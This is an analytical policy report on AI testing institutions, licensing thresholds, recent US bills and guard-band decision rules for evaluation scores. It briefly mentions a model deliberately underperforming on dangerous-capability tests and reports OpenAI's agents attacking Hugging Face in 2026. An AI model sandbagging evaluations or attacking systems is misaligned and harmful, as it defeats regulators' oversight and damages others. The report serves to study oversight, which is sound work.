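Financial auditing supports part of the argument. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that the audits failed to expose. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and by banning auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit.

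Inspection seems to have helped. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive.

Financial auditing still has serious problems, even with accreditation, inspections and two decades of practice under the board. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure was 39% in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. A weak audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

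The 2002 reforms left one incentive largely in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. The clearinghouse would go further by assigning auditors to companies. The best evidence for doing this comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had previously hired their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

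Assigning auditors would be harder in AI. The Gujarat auditors measured the same pollutants with established methods, and financial auditors have common accounting rules, but two honest AI auditors could give the same model very different scores. Perhaps only a few firms can competently test for biological risks, and some will have worked for the developer before. The clearinghouse would need to publish its conflict-of-interest rules and choose by lottery when several firms qualify.

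It would also need to keep its own information confidential. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the PCAOB leaked lists of planned inspections to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, which had hired some of their former colleagues. KPMG used the lists to review the audits that inspectors were about to check, and later paid a $50 million penalty. An AI evaluator who took secret test questions to a new job at a developer could do similar damage. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

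The opt-in design is probably the proposal's biggest weakness, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Buyers and insurers might insist on an audit, but they would have little influence over a model that the developer keeps for itself.

### Independence from government

The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because it expects federal agencies to become less neutral. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a law was unclear, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president might be able to influence who gets accreditation. Even the PCAOB, which is legally a private non-profit, got new leadership after the changes of president in 2021 and 2025.

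NIST's AI work shows how politics can affect measurement without anyone altering a score. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Elected governments are entitled to decide which risks to spend public money studying, and the framework is voluntary. But a model that steers home buyers by race would still do so if federal documents stopped mentioning the problem, and fewer people might test for it.

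The testing centre's mandate creates another conflict. Since June 2025, the centre has had to serve as industry's main contact in government as well as oppose foreign regulation. The first aim on its list for March 2026 was to support the spread of AI through the American economy. But it also has to tell the government when an American model is dangerous, which could slow that spread.

The United States had this problem with nuclear power, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics accused the commission of neglecting safety for the industry's benefit. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The AI centre's conflict is milder because the centre can't license anything, but the conflict would become much more serious if a licence depended on the centre's results.

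The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one director lost the job within days in April 2026, and that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior centre officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

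ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that critics feared officials might change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but more influence and money would not address the critics' concern. A tester whose results feed into a legal decision needs protection from people who might prefer a different result.

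The centre was still publishing some research, although the same article claimed it had stopped. NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model released in mid-August, and the incident practices from October. But members of Congress had begun asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems were no longer appearing.

Government testers also need someone to check their work. Under the White House's voluntary framework, the NSA's director both sets a classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Because these centres depend on the government,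 they are a better check on the NSA's technical mistakes than on political pressure.

### NIST or a separate body

The best reason to keep the work at NIST is that it already has much of what a new body would need: metrologists, links to standards committees, an accreditation programme and working agreements with the main developers. A new agency might spend its first years hiring people and negotiating access while the models it was supposed to test kept improving.

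The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to turn the centre into an independent security and regulatory agency outside the Commerce Department. A law would make the centre's position more secure, since in 2025 the commerce secretary changed its name and mission with an announcement. A separate agency would also be free of the duty to promote American AI. But the same agency would then both run the tests and make regulatory decisions based on them, and officials who had refused a licence might be reluctant to admit that the test was wrong.

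Britain's institute has earned a strong reputation although it is a directorate of a government department and not legally independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and recruiting excellent technical staff on government salaries. They also think it can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Its example suggests that skilled staff and published results matter at least as much as legal independence.

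Britain can't fully solve its access problem alone. The parliamentary committee lists the lack of statutory access powers as a gap, and notes that most developers of the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, but it would have much less influence over a model that a Californian company used only in California.

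Congress does have power over the American developers. It could keep measurement at NIST, write the centre's duties into law without the promotional ones, and let a separate regulator order companies to submit models for testing. The centre would publish its methods and report its results to the regulator, which would make the decision. Companies might then share less with NIST voluntarily, since they could lose a licence over a bad result. American aviation partly addresses that problem by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration receives the safety lessons without the pilots' names. NIST could similarly keep early research tests confidential and separate from the formal tests that count towards a licence, as long as it had to report any immediate danger.

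## Thresholds in AI laws and licensing proposals

A licence is official permission that someone needs before doing something, and that the authority can refuse. In the United States, for example, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined its trial results and approved it.

Laws and bills on AI use several other tools, and people sometimes call them licensing too:

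| Tool | What the developer must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may accept an invitation | Ask |
| Registration | File its name and details, and perhaps pay a fee | Penalise a missing or false filing |
| Reporting | Disclose its safety plans, test results or incidents | Penalise a late or false report |
| Compulsory testing | Hand over the model for tests | Penalise a refusal, and sometimes act on the results |
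| Stop order | Suspend a model when ordered to | Stop a model that it has found to be dangerous |
| Licence | Get permission first | Refuse permission |

A licence requirement and a stop order can both keep a dangerous model out of use, but an inconclusive test has opposite effects under the two, and this difference matters more when tests are worse. A developer that needs a licence has to show that its model is acceptable, so an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market. To issue a stop order, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, so the same result leaves the model on sale.

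### Four kinds of threshold

Whichever tool a legislature chooses, it has to decide which models or companies the tool covers. Current laws and proposals use four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | The arithmetic done during training |
| Company size | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue or spending, from the company's accounts |
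| Measured capability | Hacking ability above a set level | Performance on a valid test, with good elicitation and an error estimate |
| Estimated risk | Benefits that outweigh the risk of catastrophe | Test results combined with estimates of attackers, safeguards and damage |

Engineers and accountants can already measure the first two. Capability and risk are much closer to what governments worry about, but the infrastructure for measuring them is mostly unfinished.

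### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For most language models, it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, including its weights. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

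Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model that three government institutes tested together in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

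An inspector could check the result against the hardware used. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta's ran at roughly 40% of that speed, which gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by about 16%, but the model falls on the same side of each limit under either estimate.

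The formula can greatly overestimate compute if someone counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. A law also has to specify which training counts. California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

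### Why compute is a weak guide to danger

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own plans before training starts, and because almost every company is far below the limit. Compute thresholds also don't require anyone to keep test questions secret, and a model can't lower its training compute by deliberately doing badly, as it might in a test of dangerous abilities.

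But training compute indicates very little about a model's capabilities. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Training V3 took only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold.

Training methods also keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model trained with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations could match an earlier one trained with 10²⁶, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

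A training compute threshold can miss capabilities gained after training or from another model's training. An agent can do more with better tools and a larger token budget, and a small model can learn from a large model's answers. A threshold can also cover a harmless model, such as a weather forecasting model trained with a lot of compute.

These faults matter much less if the compute threshold only decides which models need closer testing, just as doctors use age to decide who should be offered a cancer scan. Using compute to decide which models are too dangerous to release would be much harder to defend.

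### Company size, capability and risk

A size threshold spares small companies paperwork. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, adds two size tiers to a 10²⁶ compute threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Over the previous three years, a "large" developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one must have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

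Companies must meet both conditions to count as large, so a laboratory funded by investors could spend $5 billion without qualifying. This gap is significant if the laboratory builds powerful models only for its own use, because it might have almost no revenue.

A capability threshold avoids this problem but needs a test. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would forbid systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. According to their summary, the ban also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

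A tester would first have to choose which humans to compare the model with. Today's best models already outscore most people on many written exams, so a loose reading of the ban might cover products now on sale. If the comparison is with the best expert in every field, the ban might cover nothing yet. Testers would also need to estimate how much a stranger could improve the model cheaply, and this elicitation work has no clear point at which to stop. They also could not safely run a realistic test of whether a model can overthrow a government.

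Risk thresholds are common in older industries. American regulators expect the designers of large aircraft to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure to around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate such a small probability because they have failure records for valves, wires and engines.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a risk threshold without a number. It would require a very large developer's safeguards to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Weighing benefits against risk is the right comparison in principle, but two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about a model that speeds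 up cancer research and slightly raises the chance of a pandemic, because neither could estimate the chance of a pandemic with much confidence.

### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use compute thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
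| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notifying the European Commission; evaluating the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and securing the model | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report at release and reports of critical safety incidents | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
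| California SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework that the company must follow | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | The same compute and revenue figures as California | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with a state office | The state legislature |

Under each of these laws, a developer that crosses the threshold has to do more work and disclose more, but it doesn't need a licence or any other permission to train or release the model. The European Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

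The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", but its developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. This is a sensible way to use a weak measure, although both routes depend on good evidence about capabilities.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. There was no official test for whether a model crossed that risk threshold. A later agreement with the governor removed the threshold and brought the law much closer to California's.

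### American licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave licensing its first big push in Washington in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that two months later the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included a licensing regime for high-risk AI development in his list of possible rules. He wanted objective third parties or, preferably, a new government body to do the testing.

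The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, was more worried that two or three companies would control the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same hearing that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licensing by an independent body.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), introduced that December by five senators from both parties, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work related to biology, chemistry, nuclear material or hacking. A new office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed these models before deployment. Every two years, the commerce secretary would have advised Congress on whether to change the definition of covered models as their dangerous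 abilities developed. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The compute threshold is again 10²⁶, and publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A developer would have to take part in the tests before deploying a model, but the bill does not yet amount to licensing because it sets no pass mark.

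The bills of 2026 mostly avoid licensing models:

- **Great American AI Act (draft, June).** It would give NIST's testing centre a basis in law but keep its standards voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.
- **Secure AI Development Act (July).** Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, along with voluntary incident reports, as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relays.
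- **AI Kill Switch Act (July).** Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their most powerful systems down, and the homeland security secretary could order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
- **FRONTIER Act (July).** It would license the testers. Very large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" with a federal licence.
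- **Senate draft (September).** Negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The FRONTIER Act would also require registration. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and unlike a licensing authority, officials could not reject it because a model is dangerous. The commerce secretary could instead issue a stop order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full written one.

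The bill would require a new under secretary of commerce to review its compute threshold at least every two years, taking improvements in algorithms into account, but the under secretary could only raise it. This seems to be a mistake. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, the threshold would need to come down, and only Congress could lower it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the main exception to the trend. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, it would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. If the agency could reject a model at review, the bill would create a licensing system, the strictest yet proposed in Congress.

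None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The White House testing framework

The federal government's threshold comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directed several agencies, in consultation with NIST, to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

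A developer that chooses to take part goes through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing meets the definition.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence.

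The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met the main companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

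The public therefore doesn't know the tasks, the passing level, the token budget or whether the NSA estimates its errors. The order's definition also leaves out biology and chemistry, so a model very good at helping with a biological virus but poor at hacking wouldn't be covered.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet a secret threshold, and that outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal rule. Keeping the tasks secret protects the test, but the reason for also keeping the decision procedure secret is much less clear.

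Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, saying the government had asked it to. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that companies now effectively need permission.

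The think tank is a liberal opponent of the administration, but the sequence of events supports much of its case. A company that has seen a rival lose its product will probably treat a request as an order. But two episodes aren't enough to establish a stable system, and a company that refused a request under the framework could at least argue in court that no law required it to comply.

In September, the administration added another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight signed by six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has four tiers and includes independent evaluators, but it isn't binding (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

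### Whether measurement or licensing should come first

People who want measurement to come before licensing, as Anthropic proposed in 2023, argue that a licence can't be fair without a valid test. A company could lose a product worth billions because a testing laboratory chose a poor prompt, while a competitor with a more dangerous model passed. When the British and American institutes tested the same model on reading comprehension, their scores differed by nine points. A court might reasonably throw out a licensing decision that depended on which institute ran the test.

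A bad licence could also make people less safe, because a developer holding one might feel less need to look for dangers the official test missed.

Supporters of licensing reply that good tests won't appear until someone has to use them. The makers of voluntary tests earn little money, and developers can withdraw their models whenever they like. A legal duty to test would create paying customers for evaluators and guarantee access to the models they need to study.

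The history of drug regulation gives this argument some support. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA didn't issue detailed criteria for such investigations until 1970, but by then the duty had begun to make controlled trials a normal part of drug development. The method already existed when Congress acted, though, since British researchers had run a randomised trial of streptomycin in the 1940s. Tests of hacking ability may be at about that stage now. Tests of whether a model would help an amateur cause a pandemic are probably further behind.

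Waiting is also risky. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while the government was still writing its framework. Tests also keep going out of date, so a legislature that waited for settled science might never enact licensing.

People who want reliable measurements before regulation and those who want regulation now are partly arguing about different powers. The case for waiting is strong when a law would let officials refuse a model because of its score, but weak when a law would require developers to submit models for testing, since researchers need those tests to learn which measurements work. Congress could require access and testing now, and allow refusals later, one danger at a time, once different laboratories get similar scores and research shows that the scores are related to harm.

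Under the FRONTIER Act, companies' duty to hire a verifier would begin no earlier than a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take the work. This avoids ordering companies to buy a service that doesn't exist, but the Act sets no deadline for the first licence. To grant one, the under secretary would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. An honest official might struggle to make that finding today, which could postpone the duty indefinitely.

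The bill also leaves little time to prepare. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions section creates the under secretary's office, which would then have 180 days to write the main rules. NIST has already spent longer than that on one document, its draft guide to automated evaluations.

Sanders and Casar would instead make development wait for the rules. Their pause would prevent new dangers from advanced models, at least in the United States, while officials built the tests, and it would give every AI company a strong reason to help finish them. But it would delay useful models until the tests were ready, and a new cabinet department could easily take years to start operating.

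### Objections to licensing itself

Some people would oppose licensing even if the tests were excellent. Their most common worry is that licensing would entrench large firms, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an application that would ruin a start-up. Some critics became more suspicious because Altman was an early supporter of licensing.

A high threshold largely addresses the concern that small companies can't afford to apply for a license. At the rate Meta's chips worked, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 81 million chip-hours, or roughly $160 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A company that can pay for that can usually afford an application. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will address the concern less well because smaller companies will start to cross it.

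Avoiding licences doesn't guarantee fair competition either. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported discontent with the White House's private framework. A start-up can at least read a published licensing rule and plan for it.

Licensing also gives politicians a way to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress says a president could delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. It notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. The usual protections are written reasons from officials, time limits and a right to appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act includes all three for its stop orders and puts the burden of proof on the commerce secretary. The events of June suggest that a government without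 a licensing law can still block a model, possibly with fewer of these protections.

Licensing can also slow progress. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching the American market. Other researchers replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have done little good. An AI licence could have a similar effect, which would be easy to miss because people notice a harmful product more easily than a useful one that never appeared.

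An American licensing requirement couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights in China. The United States could still forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed model, which would make it harder to use on a large scale. But the ban would do little to stop a criminal who rents a few servers in another country.

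## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A licensing law requires a yes or a no, but a test produces a score with a margin of error, so someone has to set a rule for scores close to the limit. Metrologists call this a decision rule. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditors, calls for a laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before testing, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

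### Two errors and the guard band

A regulator can mistakenly clear a model that is over the limit or stop one that is under it. In its 2012 guidance on conformity assessment, JCGM calls these errors false acceptance and false rejection. It calls their probabilities "consumer's risk" and "producer's risk", after the people each error usually harms. False acceptance of a dangerous AI model could also harm people who never used it.

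The simplest rule is to compare the score with the limit, but when the score is almost exactly at the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. A guard band moves the passing score away from the limit, which makes either wrong passes or wrong failures less likely but the other more likely, so reducing both requires a better measurement.

### A worked example

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that would succeed at 60% or more of a certain kind of hacking task. A laboratory gives a model 200 such tasks, with five attempts at each, and it scores 56%. The standard error is 2.5 points, as in the earlier example of a 200-question test.

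The regulator decides that it should wrongly clear a model exactly at the limit no more than 5% of the time. On a bell curve, 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value. Using the unrounded standard error of 2.53 points, the passing score is

60 − 1.645 × 2.53 ≈ 55.8%

The model scored slightly more than that, so the regulator doesn't clear it, and the developer needs a licence.

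If the laboratory had used 400 tasks, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points and the passing score about 57.1%. The same score of 56% would have passed, because the regulator would have had better evidence that the same model was under the limit.

This is how often the regulator would clear models with different true success rates, assuming the standard error is the same for all of them:

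| True success rate | No guard band, 200 tasks | Guard band, 200 tasks | Guard band, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 98% | 63% | 87% |
| 58% | 79% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 62% | 21% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 200 tasks, the guard band would stop more than a third of models whose true rate is 55%, which is under the limit. With 400 tasks, it would stop about one in eight.

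The law must also specify which of NIST's two kinds of accuracy the 60% refers to. If it refers to success on those particular 200 tasks, the standard error is only 1.2 points and the passing score is about 58%, so the model passes without extra tasks. A developer might well argue for that reading in court.

### Why elicitation matters more

JCGM's method assumes the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about, but AI testers usually can't correct for weak elicitation.

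Suppose a second laboratory tests the same model with a better prompt and better tools, and the score rises five points to 61%. The model is over the legal limit, so it fails with or without a guard band. By comparison, doubling the number of tasks moved the passing score by only 1.2 points.

Extra tasks can even make the decision worse. If a model's true success rate is 60% but the testers' poor methods elicit only 55%, the 55% row of the table applies. The regulator would wrongly clear this model 63% of the time with 200 tasks and 87% with 400, while believing the risk was 5%.

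The regulator could subtract another five points from the passing score as an allowance for weak elicitation, but nobody knows the right allowance. A fixed allowance would also treat a laboratory that spent a month on its prompts the same as one that spent an afternoon. A better rule would probably require testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and token budget until the score stops rising, and only then apply the guard band. This costs more, and someone might still find a better method later.

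### Who has to prove what

The guard band in the example requires the developer to prove that its model is under the limit, whereas a guard band on the other side of the limit requires the government to prove that the model is over it. JCGM illustrates the second kind with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, officers should ticket drivers only at about 107 km/h or above, to be 99.9% sure they were speeding.

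The government could be 95% sure that an AI model was over the 60% limit only if the model scored at least 64.2% on the 200-task test. If the score were between 55.8% and 64.2%, neither side could prove its case, so a model that scored 56% would need a licence but would not be subject to a stop order.

The burden of proof also affects how much developers want a good test. A developer that has to prove its model is under the limit gains from a more precise test, because a smaller margin of error lets the model score closer to the limit and still pass. If the government has to prove that the model is over the limit, the developer gains from uncertainty, which it can create by giving testers little time or access. This is a strong reason to put the burden on developers, at least for the most serious dangers. But nobody can completely prove that a model lacks an ability, so the law would have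 to define how much testing is enough. Otherwise officials could keep a harmless model off the market forever.

Two laboratories with different standard errors would have different passing scores for the same model. ILAC describes how regulators in other fields avoid this. The World Anti-Doping Agency sets one margin for all its laboratories, based on the largest uncertainty it accepts. An AI regulator could similarly fix the passing score at 55.8% and reject any test with a standard error above 2.5 points.

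### How wide the margin should be

The 5% in the example is a convention. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. One way to make it is to compare the expected costs of the two errors. If wrongly clearing a model is R times as costly as wrongly stopping one, the regulator should clear a model only when the probability that it is over the limit is less than

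1 / (1 + R)

For the 200-task test, this gives:

| Cost of wrongly clearing, relative to wrongly stopping | Highest acceptable risk | Passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 60.0% |
| 19 times | 5% | 55.8% |
| 99 times | 1% | 54.1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 52.2% |

(The calculation assumes that the regulator knew almost nothing about the model's ability before the test.)

The margin should be wide when a model that fails only has to undergo a closer test, because wrongly failing it does little harm. A narrower margin is easier to justify if failing means that the developer can't sell the model at all, though a possible pandemic would still justify a wider margin than a possible wave of credit card fraud.

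A cautious rule stops many acceptable products. In one of JCGM's examples, a factory makes 100 electrical resistors, 90 of which meet the specification. An inspection with a guard band accepts 84, only one of which is faulty, but seven of the 16 it rejects are good. The loss could be much larger when officials wrongly stop an AI model, because its developer may have spent a billion dollars on it.

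ILAC also describes a rule with four results instead of two, usually with a guard band of about two standard errors on each side of the limit. In the example, a model would pass below 55%, pass conditionally from 55% to 60%, fail conditionally from 60% to 65%, and fail above 65%. If a model scored 56%, the regulator could let the developer release it to a limited group while the laboratory ran more tasks. This wouldn't work for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall the copies if the later results are bad.

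### How developers have handled doubtful cases

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that might have reached "High" hacking ability under the company's safety framework. A model at that level could, for example, automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that OpenAI used as warning signs of this ability: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and complete operations in a simulated network.

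GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated network lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards.

This is a guard band expressed in words instead of numbers, and it puts the burden of proof on the model's developer. But it applies only to a model that passes all three tests. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would fail at least one 27% of the time. OpenAI's leaders also consider other evidence, which should lower the risk of overlooking such a model.

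The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough to count as High. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference was about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. That test alone was little reason to classify the two models differently.

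OpenAI could treat a model as High as a precaution because that level doesn't prevent a release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company can deploy a High model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The next level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, so a false alarm there would be much more disruptive. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* classified all three GPT-5.6 models as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI judged them to be below Critical for hacking and reported that the two stronger models had failed to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Because this is a negative result, its reliability depends on how well the testers elicited the models' capabilities.

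Anthropic had the same problem with biology. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

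Anthropic has since moved away from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and that third parties ideally decide whether it is adequate. Such an argument is more flexible than a passing score but much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that Anthropic had judged how well Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. The employees probably know the model well, but they work for its developer, and a regulator couldn't calculate a meaningful guard band from their answers.

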